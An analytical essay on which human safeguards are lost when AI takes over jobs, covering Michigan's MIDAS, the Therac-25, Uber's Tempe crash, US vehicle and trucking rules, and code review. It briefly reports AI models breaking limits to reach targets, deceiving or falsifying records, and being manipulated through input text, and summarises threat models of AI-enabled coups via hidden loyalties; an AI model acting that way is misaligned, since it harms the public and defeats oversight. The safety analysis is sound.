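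People and chatbots can both be manipulated, but a purchasing clerk can phone the manager to check whether an exception is genuine, while a chatbot may have only text to go on. Anyone who can add to that text can try to change the chatbot's behaviour. In Okamoto and colleagues' experiment, an employee's messages could make an obedient chatbot break the law, or a disobedient one follow it. Permission to make an exception should therefore arrive through a separate channel that employees cannot write to.

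AI can also fail suddenly when conditions change. A driving test can be short because someone who drives well on one street is unlikely to drive terribly on the next. That assumption is less safe for AI. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on increasingly long inputs. Most declined gradually up to 128,000 tokens, but beyond that some suddenly got much worse. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) reports that agents controlling a physical or simulated body can fail after a few steps, while agents browsing the web can handle the same number. A good result in one setting is therefore weak evidence about another, and an AI system's permit should cover only the conditions in which it has been tested.

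| Failing | People | AI | Consequence for the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Make more mistakes after long hours | Doesn't tire, but mistakes build up over long tasks | Rewrite: check work between steps instead of limiting hours |
| Drink | Can be temporarily unfit to work | Lacks it, though sensors can get dirty | Drop breath tests; add a check before use |
| Distraction | Look away or lose concentration | Can overlook facts in long inputs | Rewrite: test on inputs of realistic length and show vital facts separately |
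| Greed | Take risks or break rules for money | Has no use for money, but may break limits to reach a target | Drop bonus rules; keep limits on the act and review targets |
| Rule-breaking under pressure | Give in to managers, deadlines or temptation | Shares it, to a degree that varies by model | Keep the rule; block forbidden acts and fine the company |
| Fraud and misconduct | Deceive others, usually in secret | Sometimes deceives or falsifies records | Keep access controls and records the operator cannot edit |
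| Conflict of interest | Favour their own money, friends or work | Often favours its own answers | Rewrite: use a judge from another developer |
| Leaving a problem to others | Assume that somebody else will act | Shares it when working in teams | Keep a named safety lead with the power to act |
| One fault in every copy | Differ from one another | New | Add gradual releases and a way to stop every copy |
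| Manipulation through input text | Fall for tricks, but can check who is asking | New in this form | Add a separate channel for permissions |
| Sudden failure in unfamiliar conditions | Usually get worse gradually | New in this form | Add a limit to tested conditions |

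## Protections that people supplied without a written rule

Workers who want to put pressure on an employer without striking sometimes "work to rule", doing only what the rules require. Work usually slows down because the rules don't describe the whole job. An AI system built from a written job description may always work this way, doing only what the description says.

We can sort safeguards by the failings they catch only if someone has listed them. A taxi driver who pulls over when a passenger shouts provides an *unwritten safeguard*, one that no rule requires. So does a bank cashier who asks a frightened-looking customer why he is emptying his account. A cash machine checks his PIN and dispenses the money without asking why he wants it.

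To find these protections, a reviewer can ask what people contributed to the process, what would have taken too much of their time to do, and what they would have refused to do.

### What the person was there for

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to look for benefit fraud. Without any human involvement, it flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked, charged those who didn't reply with fraud, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that an audit later found 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% in cases that a person had reviewed.

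This was not an experiment, so the two groups of cases may have differed. Human review also did very badly, with a 44% error rate. Still, an official who saw hundreds of people fail to answer a fraud charge might have wondered whether they had received it. After a class-action lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles for a person in an automated process, and correcting errors is only one of them. Some of the examples in this table are theirs.

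| Role | What the person adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Catches errors and bias, or fits a decision to the individual | A doctor knows that a patient refuses blood transfusions, though the software's risk estimate assumes one is possible |
| Resilience | Takes over or stops the process in an emergency | A pilot takes control from a faulty autopilot |
| Justification | Gives reasons | A judge explains a prison sentence |
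| Dignity | Treats the affected party as more than a set of data | An official listens to a claimant before stopping a benefit |
| Accountability | Answers for the result | A doctor makes the final decision after reading the software's advice |
| Stand-in | Shows that somebody has done something about the risk | A manager signs every decision, perhaps without reading it |
| Friction | Slows things down | A person has to approve each trade |
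| "Warm body" | Keeps a job | A driver stays in an automated lorry because a union insisted |
| Interface | Helps people use the system | A tax adviser enters a client's details and explains the answer |

Some of these roles do little for the affected party. The "warm body" role protects the worker. That may be a good reason to keep somebody, but it doesn't make the work safer. Crootof and colleagues warn that professionals often defend their jobs by saying that they catch errors. If errors are the worry, a regulator could demand more accurate software instead. The accountability role can even protect the company, when a powerless employee takes the blame.

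The role also determines what the person needs. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains a decision only has to understand it. One person often fills several roles, so a substitute that fills one role can leave the others unfilled. A better fraud program might have corrected Michigan's errors, but the people it accused would still have had nobody to argue with.

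Dignity is the most disputed role. Some people think it is demeaning for a machine to make an important decision about someone, however good the decision is. Others think dignity depends on having a chance to be heard and to challenge the result, which software might partly provide. The answer probably depends on the decision. Crootof and colleagues point out that dignity doesn't require a human to decide how to respond to an incoming missile, but they think a person facing prison may have a claim to a human decision-maker even if an algorithm could predict reoffending better than a judge.

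Removing people can also make a written rule stop applying. The US National Security Agency reportedly kept its staff away from much of the material it collected, on the theory that a computer's scan was not a "search" under the Constitution. A reviewer should therefore check which laws apply only when a person does the work.

### What used to be too expensive

Some protections didn't depend on anyone's good judgement. They existed because people's time costs money.

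American court records have long been public, and some contain bank details and social security numbers. When the records were on paper, a snooper had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the files and read perhaps thousands of pages. *Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) argues that this effort protected people's privacy much as a law would. Once courts put searchable records online, the protection disappeared, though no legislature had voted to remove it.

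Surden calls such a protection a *latent structural constraint*, meaning a difficulty that comes from the current state of technology and happens to prevent something unwanted. People build garden fences to make entry difficult, but nobody designed paper files to keep information secret, so nobody was responsible for noticing when they stopped doing so.

While they last, these constraints can be stronger than laws. A speed limit only threatens drivers with a fine, but a car that cannot exceed 100 miles an hour keeps them below that speed without any police. But such constraints can fail suddenly when the cost of doing what they prevent falls. One of Surden's examples was the expense of secretly sequencing somebody's DNA to look for disease risks. Sequencing a genome cost millions of dollars when he wrote and now costs a few hundred.

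Surden suggests asking which cost a new technology reduces, what unwanted behaviour that cost was preventing, and what else could prevent it. He was writing about privacy, but the questions also apply to jobs. A health insurer, for example, might pay clerks to search claims for technical reasons to refuse them. The clerks' wages make this worthwhile only for large claims, so small ones get paid. If software can check each claim for a few pence, people with small claims lose a protection that no written rule provided and that the clerks may not have known they were providing.

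Banning insurers from using AI to read claims would also prevent them from using it to pay honest claims faster. Surden notes that high costs block good uses along with bad ones, and he advises restricting only the behaviour known to be harmful. Here, a law could limit the grounds on which an insurer may refuse a small claim. It would be best to pass it before the software is common, because people who had already lost the protection would have to campaign for what looks like a new right.

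### What the Therac-25's designers took out

Equipment can also provide protection that nobody has recorded. The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. That beam could give the patient a massive overdose if the target was not in place.

The Therac-20, an earlier model of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, had hardware interlocks, physical devices that stopped the beam when the machine was set up wrongly. The Therac-25 had none and relied on its computer alone for safety, according to Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) counts six known overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries.

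Two of the Therac-25 accidents happened at a hospital in Tyler, Texas. The operator typed the wrong treatment mode and quickly corrected it, but the software didn't register the correction properly. *The Therac-25 Incidents*, a teaching case study, adds that the software of the older Therac-20 contained the same error. The older machine's interlocks had limited the consequences, so its safety record made the software look better than it was.

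A reviewer might have listed "operator chooses the wrong settings" as the reason for the interlocks and decided that a computer could check the settings instead. The reviewer would have missed "computer gets the settings wrong", which had not yet hurt anybody, though there were clues. Leveson and Turner describe a physicist in Chicago who noticed that a Therac-20 blew its fuses when new students used it, because they typed things in unusual orders. Before removing a safeguard, it is worth counting how often it operates and finding out why each time, even if no accident follows.

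People supplied an unwritten safeguard here too. After the second accident in Tyler, the hospital's physicist and the operator worked at the machine until they could reproduce the fault, which the manufacturer's engineers had failed to do. They found that it depended on how fast the operator typed. Less persistent people might have accepted the manufacturer's assurances and resumed treating patients.

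Leveson and Turner say that most accidents involving computers come from faulty requirements, not coding errors, so better programming alone would not solve the problem. The software does what its designers asked, but they forgot to mention a condition it would meet. A person often deals with such a condition without realising that the instructions left it out, so the omission may become apparent only after the person has gone.

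A backup adds little if the same mistake can disable both the machine and the backup. In *The Therac-25*, a look back after 30 years, Leveson notes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

### The second person in Uber's test cars

Uber's early test cars in Arizona carried two employees. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over from the automated driving system, and the other sat beside them with a laptop, noting anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber cut the crew to one. It had fitted a tablet that made taking notes easier, and with one person per car it could test more cars.

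Removing the second employee made sense if their job was to take notes. But NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US accident board's report on the collision that followed, notes that the second person could also spot hazards, and that their presence reminded the driver to do the job properly. Uber also encouraged employees to report colleagues who broke its rules, such as the ban on using phones, but a driver working alone had no colleague to see them. The cars had cameras pointing at the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

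Uber had also set the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving. The radars of the two systems used the same frequencies and could confuse each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Uber's replacement was weaker in some respects. When it detected an emergency that needed hard braking, it waited a second in case of a false alarm. If the braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent the crash after that second, it slowed the car only gradually and sounded an alert. Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to intervene.

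On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars was travelling at about 44 miles an hour in Tempe when a woman pushed her bicycle across the road in front of it. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict where she was going. Uber had not designed the system to expect pedestrians away from crossings, although Uber's staff met them regularly and its driver training covered them.

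The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited out its built-in one-second delay. The driver had been streaming a television programme on her phone and had looked down for about five of the last six seconds. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit and killed a pedestrian at 39 miles an hour.

The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It listed contributing factors that included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight, and the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. It also found that Uber had removed one layer of protection by turning off the factory braking and another by removing the second employee. Losing the second employee mattered more because the factory braking was already off.

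Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements to see how its braking system would have responded. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an obvious interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organisation, replicated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot.

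Nobody can know what the second employee would have done. Most people would probably object if the driver next to them were watching television, but two bored colleagues could have watched it together. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and left Volvo's braking on. Its engineers had resolved the technical conflict between the two systems in about nine months by changing the frequency of Uber's radars and working with Volvo on which system should take priority.

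### Refusing to take part

A subordinate who is ordered to do something terrible may refuse or tell other people. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that this possibility has protected countries from their own leaders. A leader who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers and officials to carry out the plan, but may need hardly any of them if AI systems can do their work.

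They describe three ways a takeover could happen. A head of state could insist on military and government AI that is loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that other people use. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan the takeover. Their proposed remedies include testing AI systems for hidden loyalties, ensuring that no small group has sole access to the best ones, and designing military systems to refuse illegal orders.

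In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe and colleagues develop the last idea. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that would break the law for whoever controls them, without fear of prison. So they want designers to build agents that refuse to break a broad set of laws, whoever gives the order. They also suggest that the law could place duties on AI agents without giving them rights.

An AI agent that only follows the law would replace part of the protection people provided. A person may refuse an order because it is illegal, but also because it is cruel. A leader who controls parliament can make a cruel order legal, and the agent would then carry it out.

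Anthropic tries to cover that gap in the constitution it published for its AI model, Claude, in January 2026. The company describes conscience and professional culture as a backstop for cases the law misses, and it doesn't want standards to fall below those of conscientious human professionals as AI takes over more work. It wants Claude to do careful work even if nobody will check it, to point out when an instruction seems mistaken, and not to deceive other people on a client's behalf. It also wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that seizures of power have usually needed, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks.

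A human employee who has objected to wrongdoing and refused to take part can still report it to a regulator or a journalist. Anthropic has for now told Claude to more or less rule out such reports unless somebody with the authority has approved them. Its reasons are that Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for handling reports from an AI. These reasons are sensible, since a model that talks to millions of people could make a great many false accusations, but the restriction still removes a protection that human employees provided. A company that replaces its accounts department with AI could restore some of that protection by giving the agents an approved way to report suspected fraud to someone outside the chain of command, such as an auditor.

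One could object that human refusal was never much of a safeguard. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment, 26 of 40 people kept giving what they believed were electric shocks, up to the highest level, because a man in a lab coat told them to. Many soldiers have fired on crowds when ordered to, and whistleblowers often lose their careers. An AI system that refuses reliably might be an improvement.

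Refusal to take part in a plot doesn't have to be common to be useful. Suppose a plot needs 100 people and each has a 2% chance of refusing and warning somebody. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Real people influence one another, so the true figure could be much lower or higher, but a plotter has to worry about all of them. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Fear of refusal also stops some leaders from giving the order at all, and a count of past refusals misses those cases.

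A hundred copies of one AI model are more like one person than a hundred. If each copy has a 2% chance of refusing and they all reach the same decision, the chance that any of them refuses is still 2%. Training could raise it to 99%, which would be far better than relying on people, but whoever controls the training could also lower it to zero, much faster than anyone could retrain a human army.

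Existing models can also refuse a direct order to break a rule but still break it to reach a target, as some of Ling and colleagues' portfolio managers did. People who give improper orders often don't ask outright, so a test of whether an AI accountant will refuse to commit fraud should include a boss who says only that the quarter's profits have to look better.

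## Driving: which rules were for the driver and which for everyone else

Every new car sold in the United States must meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which cover everything from brakes to door locks. NHTSA's *Modernizing Safety Standards for Automated Vehicles* describes a research project that examined 81 of these standards to see how each could apply to unusual vehicle designs. By early December 2026, NHTSA had finalized only one set of changes for cars without a steering wheel and pedals, the 2022 crash-protection rule. It had proposed changes to six more standards during 2026, but carmakers must meet the old versions until it issues final rules.

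| Requirement | Decision for vehicles without manual controls | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crash protection | Keep, unless the vehicle carries nobody | Final since March 2022 |
| Gear display | Drop | Proposed in March 2026 |
| Windscreen wipers, washers and defrosters | Drop | Proposed in March 2026 |
| Tyre label on the "driver's side" | Rewrite: left side | Proposed in April 2026 |
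| Brake pedal and parking-brake lever | Drop | Proposed in June 2026 |
| Stopping distance | Keep the limit; rewrite how to measure it | Limit in force; new measurement proposed in June 2026 |
| Parking brake's holding power | Keep | In force |
| Brake warning light | Rewrite: visible from every seat | Proposed in June 2026 |
| Some controls for indicators, hazard lights and headlight beams | Drop | Proposed in October 2026 |
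| Blue-green lamps for automated driving | Add, but optional | Proposed in October 2026 |
| Rear visibility, stability control and sun visors | Not yet known | On the July 2026 rulemaking agenda |
| Behaviour tests for the ADS | Add | Early planning |

### Crash protection

A crash hurts the people in a car just as much when a computer is driving, so NHTSA kept its crash-protection standards for vehicles that carry people. It still had to amend 13 of them, with more than 15,000 words of new text, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*.

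One reason for the length is that the old text described seats by where the driver sat. The rules on front air bags treated the left front seat as the driver's. Carmakers had to make sure the passenger's air bag would not kill a small child, often by switching it off when a child was in the seat. These child-safety rules didn't cover the driver's seat, because nobody expected a child to sit behind the steering wheel. Without a steering wheel, the left front seat is another passenger seat, so NHTSA applied the passenger's rules to both, which made the rules for the left seat stricter.

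Two of the other standards limit how badly the steering column can injure the driver. NHTSA no longer applies them to vehicles without steering controls. This makes nobody less safe, because those vehicles have no steering column.

NHTSA plans to look at sun visors. Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that a car without a human driver may not need them. But carmakers also have to use the visor to display a warning that air bags can kill children. If they remove the visor, they will need to put the warning somewhere else, because children will still ride in these cars.

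### The gear display, the tyre label and the wipers

The gear display is there to keep drivers from selecting the wrong gear, or forgetting which one they are in, and reversing into something. An automated driving system (ADS) chooses the gear itself and keeps a record of it, so NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 to Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) concludes that the display has no safety purpose in a car that only an ADS can drive.

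NHTSA also considered whether the display might protect anyone else, and decided that people in or around the car gain nothing from it, because they can't tell from the current gear what the car will do next. That seems right, since people behind a car learn from its reversing lamps that it is about to reverse, and a different standard requires those lamps. The proposal leaves the rest of the gear standard unchanged, including the device that stops an engine from starting in gear.

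The savings will probably be small. NHTSA hasn't estimated them, but it expects that without the change, manufacturers would apply for exemptions instead of fitting the display. The change would therefore mainly save them the application.

Some requirements mention the driver but have little to do with driving. Carmakers must attach a tyre information label to the "driver's side" of the car, but a car without controls doesn't have one. NHTSA would let manufacturers put the label on the left side instead (National Law Review, 2026). Deleting every clause that contains the word "driver" would remove this requirement, even though underinflated tyres can still cause a crash when a computer is driving and somebody still has to know the right pressure.

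The wipers are a harder case. NHTSA (2026) reasons that only a human driver needs a clear windscreen. But an ADS still needs clear sensors, because if ice covers them, the car may hit a pedestrian just as it might with a human driving behind a frozen windscreen.

Keeping the old rule would do little about this. Under the updated test that NHTSA wants to use for ordinary cars, a defroster has 30 minutes in severe cold to clear all of the most important area of the windscreen and 80% of a larger area. A driverless car could pass with a spotless windscreen and ice on every sensor. (A company that puts a camera behind the windscreen will presumably keep a wiper in front of it anyway.)

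So NHTSA can sensibly drop the wiper standard and still treat blocked sensors as a possible safety defect, meaning an unreasonable risk to safety. Regulators often use defect law only after something has gone wrong, but it has one advantage here, because sensors vary in type and position from car to car and a detailed cleaning rule would soon be out of date. NHTSA could also set a test that works for any design, such as covering the sensors with mud and checking that the car won't move.

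NHTSA seems to be planning a similar change for rear visibility. The current standard requires a camera that shows the driver a set of test cylinders behind the car, each about as tall as a toddler. Congress ordered the rule because drivers were backing over small children. According to Sidley, NHTSA intends to write "functional requirements" for vehicles without human drivers to detect the cylinders. If it does, these vehicles could omit the driver's screen but would still have to detect a child behind them. The rear-visibility rule is probably easier to convert than the wiper rule because its test already involves something outside the car.

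The same agenda covers electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. NHTSA notes that the standard was written for a person using a steering wheel. Cars can skid whoever is driving, so it makes sense to keep the protection and replace the steering wheel in the test.

### Brakes

The brake standard requires a foot pedal and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. NHTSA would replace both with a requirement that onboard systems operate the brakes. Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that manufacturers could not rely on commands from outside the vehicle. This is sensible because a car that loses its phone signal must still be able to stop.

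The stopping-distance limits would not change, but NHTSA needs a new starting point for measuring the distance. The measurement now starts when the driver applies force to the pedal. In a car with no pedal, it would start when the ADS sends the electronic command to brake. Crowell reports that NHTSA considers the two starting points equivalent for judging safety.

In the standard's basic test with cold brakes, the limit follows a formula:

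*S = 0.10V + 0.0060V²*

*V* is the car's speed in kilometres an hour and *S* is the longest permitted stopping distance in metres. A car travelling at 100 km/h (62 miles an hour) must stop within 10 + 60 = 70 metres. The first term is the distance the car covers in 0.36 seconds, which allows time for the brakes to build up force. The second term is the distance allowed for the braking itself, which quadruples when the speed doubles.

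Neither term includes the time taken to notice the danger. A driver who takes a second and a half to react at 100 km/h travels 42 metres before the measurement begins. The new definition also leaves out the time an ADS takes to recognise a pedestrian and decide what to do. Uber's test car in Tempe, for example, was programmed to wait a second before responding to an emergency. At 44 miles an hour, the car travelled about 20 metres in that second, which neither version of the test would have counted.

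The standard is about brakes, so this isn't a mistake in the proposal. Other safeguards, including eye tests, driving tests and laws against drink-driving, deal with slow reactions in human drivers. None of these apply to a car with no driver, so the public learns less about its safety from a good brake test result than it would for an ordinary car.

The parking brake must hold the car still for five minutes on a 20% slope, facing up or down. A runaway car can kill someone whether a person or an AI parked it, so this requirement stays. The brake must also stay on by purely mechanical means, so it won't release if the power fails.

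NHTSA would drop the requirement that all cars have a friction parking brake, for reasons unrelated to AI. Sidley traces the requirement to a time when the parking brake also had to serve as an emergency brake. Other devices, such as a mechanical lock on the drivetrain, can also hold a parked car. Reviewing rules for AI can reveal some that were already out of date.

The brake warning light has to move because the people who need it are now in other seats. Crowell reports that NHTSA has also asked whether a phone app or an alert inside the car would work better. An app could warn passengers before they got in, when they can most easily choose another car. But it would reach only the person who booked the ride, and only if their phone was charged. It would probably be better to add the app and keep the light.

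At a law firm's request, NHTSA gave the public another 30 days to comment on the brake proposal, until 26 August.

### Why a steering wheel brings back every old rule

A car with a steering wheel must meet all the existing standards even if an automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving. NHTSA counts controls as "manually operated" if an occupant could use them for continuous steering or control of speed, whether or not anybody does. The requirement covers ordinary cars converted into robotaxis and cars with special-purpose controls.

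The rule makes sense because someone may eventually need the controls. Suppose a robotaxi's computer fails in heavy rain and a technician comes to drive it back to the depot. The technician will need wipers, a brake pedal and a gear display as much as any other driver. NHTSA can also check whether a car has a steering wheel much more easily than whether anyone will ever use it. If it relied on the company's promise that nobody would, it would have to trust that promise for the life of the car, even after the company sold it.

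The drawback is that some equipment will hardly ever be used. Waymo's converted cars need wipers that clear the view from a seat where nobody normally sits. This is what Bennett Moses calls bad targeting, but it is fairly harmless because the cars came with wipers anyway.

Keeping the controls also lets a passenger press the brake pedal, though Waymo tells riders not to sit in the driver's seat.

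The rule also gives companies a reason to remove the steering wheel, since that would free them from several standards at once. But a firefighter can use the wheel to drive a stalled car out of the way of a fire engine, provided the company has arranged for the controls to unlock. Without controls, the firefighter has to wait for the company or a tow truck. A company that removes the wheel should give emergency crews another way to move the car.

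### Lamps and behaviour tests

Pedestrians at a crossing often look at the driver to see whether the driver has noticed them. No rule requires drivers to look back, but many do, or wave the pedestrian across. In October 2026, NHTSA proposed letting automated vehicles carry cyan lamps that show when the automated driving system is driving.

The lamps could be on only while nobody in the vehicle was expected to watch the road. They would shine steadily and all switch on and off together. A vehicle could have four to eight of them, at the front, back and sides, each at least 15 inches from the ground (Potter, *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*). Mercedes-Benz had tried turquoise lights in California and Nevada on cars that drive themselves in some conditions but still have a person at the wheel. Trucks could have the lamps too (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *Blue-green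 lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal*).

NHTSA would not require anyone to fit the cyan lamps. EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (2026) reports that the agency thinks a common signal may help other road users but doesn't have enough information to require one. The agency hasn't quantified the safety benefit. The comment period closed on 25 November.

Making the lamps optional is reasonable because they may not work, but it also makes them less useful. If only some driverless cars have lamps, a pedestrian who sees a car without them cannot tell whether a person is driving. Even a lit lamp is a poor replacement for eye contact, because it shows that the computer is driving but not that the computer has seen the pedestrian. The lamps may be more useful to a police officer who sees someone reading a newspaper at the wheel and wants to know whether the car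 is driving itself.

The same proposal would drop some requirements for the controls that drivers use to work indicators, hazard lights and headlight beams, but the lights themselves would stay. A cyclist needs to see the indicator flash whether or not a person moved a lever to start it.

Behaviour tests would do more for pedestrians than lamps do, because they would check how the car drives. According to Sidley, NHTSA says the tests will be objective, practicable and repeatable. They should also reflect where each automated driving system is meant to drive without a human, since passing only in sunny Phoenix would show little about how a car handles snow in Boston.

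NHTSA says that US vehicle law has strict requirements for objectivity, and one way to meet them is to describe every test exactly. However, a company that knows where the dummy pedestrian will appear can tune its software for that spot. A human learner could also practise the examiner's favourite route, but would find it harder to pass while still driving badly everywhere else. NHTSA could reduce the problem by publishing a range of speeds and positions and choosing among them on the day of the test.

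Sidley describes work on the tests as at the "pre-rule stage" and doubts that NHTSA will finish it under the current administration. The agency is removing old requirements much faster than it is adding new ones, partly because removing the requirement for a gear display is easier than defining good driving. As a result, cars without controls could be legal for several years with no federal test of how well they drive.

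In June 2026, NHTSA also abandoned a voluntary programme called AV STEP. Companies that joined would have reported and published information about their vehicles in return for possible exemptions from the standards. An independent assessor would have helped judge safety. Crowell reports that NHTSA expected hardly any companies to join, and that an industry group had said the burden of reporting would outweigh the benefits of joining. The National Safety Council, a safety charity, wanted the programme to be compulsory. The lack of interest shows that a voluntary programme wouldn't have worked, but it is little evidence of whether the public needed the information.

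Companies still have to report certain crashes under an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021, and the agency plans to make most of it a permanent rule. These reports can show which failings cause accidents, so they will be especially useful while there are no behaviour tests.

### The truck driver's rulebook

Truck drivers must follow many more rules than car drivers, and most of the people those rules protect are outside the truck. Fewer than one in five people killed in US crashes involving large trucks are in the truck.

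The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates trucking companies and their drivers. In 2018, the Department of Transportation announced that FMCSA's rules would no longer assume that a truck's driver is human or on board. In 2019 and 2023, FMCSA asked the public how its rules should change for automated trucks. The July 2026 agenda still listed rulemakings on automated vehicles from both FMCSA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The rules below are all final for human drivers, but regulators mostly haven't decided what should replace them in driverless trucks.

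**Hours limits.** After ten hours off duty, a goods truck driver may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour period, and must take a 30-minute break after eight hours of driving. These limits guard against tiredness, so they can be dropped for an ADS. They should still apply to any people who remain, such as someone who helps driverless trucks from a control room on a night shift, because they get tired too.

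As in the earlier lorry example, the break has a second use. Since 2020, drivers have been allowed to do other work during it, such as checking the truck.

Dropping the limits on driving hours also affects other rules. A truck with one driver stands still for more than half of every day, while a driverless truck could run for 20 hours and cover about twice the distance. Federal law requires a thorough inspection at least once a year, so a driverless truck could undergo about twice as much wear between inspections. It would be better to set the interval in miles.

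**Drug and alcohol tests.** Companies must test drivers for drugs before hiring them. They must also test for drugs and alcohol when a driver seems impaired, after certain serious crashes, and among drivers chosen at random during the year. An ADS doesn't need these tests, but a remote assistant or a mechanic who calibrates its sensors could be drunk. In aviation, US law already requires drug tests for mechanics and flight dispatchers as well as pilots. FMCSA could likewise require tests for people whose mistakes could send a driverless truck off the road.

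**Medical fitness.** A truck driver normally needs a medical examination at least every two years. The doctor checks eyesight and hearing and looks for conditions that could make the driver pass out. A self-driving truck has no driver to examine, but it still needs checks because its cameras can get scratched and its computers can shut down. It can be checked more often than a person, by testing its own sensors and computers before every trip, so it can meet the purpose of the rule better. The truck also needs a way to stop safely if a sensor or computer fails on the motorway, because self-tests don't catch every fault.

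To get a commercial licence, a driver has to pass a written test and then a practical one, which includes manoeuvring the truck and driving it on public roads. There is no federal equivalent for automated driving systems yet. The authorities can also take a licence away from a driver who keeps breaking traffic laws. A replacement for the licence should let them suspend a dangerous version of the software in every truck that uses it.

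The practical test also requires the driver to inspect the truck and explain what to look for, so the licence is partly a qualification in inspecting trucks. An ADS that drives perfectly could still be unable to crawl under a trailer to inspect it.

**The pre-trip inspection.** Before setting off, drivers must satisfy themselves that the truck is safe, including its brakes, tyres, lights and the coupling to the trailer. They must also check that the load is secure, and usually check it again within the first 50 miles. After that, they must recheck it at least every three hours or 150 miles, whichever comes first. Nearly all of these checks protect other people, and they are needed whoever is driving, because a loose steel coil is just as dangerous when the cab is empty.

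Human drivers are supposed to check their trucks before setting out, but these checks are far from perfect. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of officials who inspect trucks in North America, holds a three-day inspection campaign every year. In recent years, its inspectors have barred about one in five fully inspected vehicles from the road until they were repaired. Inspectors may pick trucks that look neglected, so the rate for all trucks could be lower.

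Driverless trucks also cause a problem for roadside inspectors. In a full inspection, the driver switches on the lights and presses the brake pedal while the inspector watches from outside or underneath. A driverless truck has nobody in the cab to do this.

In 2022, the alliance announced a separate inspection scheme for driverless trucks. Staff trained by the alliance inspect each truck before it leaves and again at intervals on a long journey. They must fix every defect they find before the truck sets off, whereas an ordinary truck can often leave a roadside inspection with minor faults. On the road, the driverless truck sends the police an electronic signal that it has passed its inspection and that its ADS is working. Officers would then normally let it go by, though they could stop it if they saw an immediate danger and could inspect it after a crash.

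This keeps the purpose of the old inspection and is stricter about defects. But the alliance is not a regulator, so its scheme is compulsory only where a government requires it.

Another weakness of the scheme is that the inspectors work for the trucking company, which loses money when a truck stays in the yard. Drivers work for the company too, but they have to ride in the truck, and an independent officer may stop them later. In the new scheme, the inspector stays behind and the officer usually lets the truck pass. Occasional surprise inspections by government officers at the depot would help, and the company's own staff could press the pedal during them.

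The driver's work between inspections is harder to replace. A driver may smell burning brakes, feel a tyre going soft, or notice another motorist pointing at the trailer. Sensors can measure tyre pressure and brake temperature, and a camera could watch the load. The driver also has to put out warning triangles after a breakdown, which an ADS cannot do. Engineers can design a replacement for each of these tasks once they have thought of it, so a company planning to remove its drivers should first ask the drivers what made them pull over in the past year.

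## Code review: what the second pair of eyes was for

At software companies, a colleague usually reads a programmer's change before it goes live. The programmer submits the change as a *pull request*, a proposal that others can read and comment on, and the colleague approves it or asks for corrections. This is a *two-person rule*, which requires someone other than the author or first decision-maker to check or approve an act. AI can now write the change, review it or do both, which few companies had in mind when they adopted the rule.

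Code review is best known for catching bugs, but it also means that a dishonest employee has to get harmful code past a colleague. The reviewer learns how the new code works, which helps if it breaks while the author is away. The approval also leaves a record of who made the change and who agreed to it.

Dishonest insiders are rare, but they can do enormous harm. In 2024, somebody planted a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool in many Linux systems, after spending about two years earning trust on the project. A Microsoft engineer found it largely by luck, after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual. Part of the back door was in the released package but not in the public source code, so even a careful reader of the source would not have seen all of it. A reliable record of how each release was made from its source might have exposed the mismatch.

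| Purpose of review | AI writes, a person reviews | A person writes, AI reviews | AI does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch bugs | Survives if the person has time to read the code | Survives if the AI is a good reviewer | Survives, but is weaker if both make the same mistakes |
| Stop a dishonest insider | Survives if the reviewer didn't give the AI its task | Weaker, because the author may be able to manipulate the AI | Lost if one person controls both |
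| Spread knowledge | Only the reviewer learns the code | Only the author knows the code | Lost unless documents replace it |
| Leave a record | Keep; add the model and who instructed it | Keep; add the model that reviewed it | Keep; add both |
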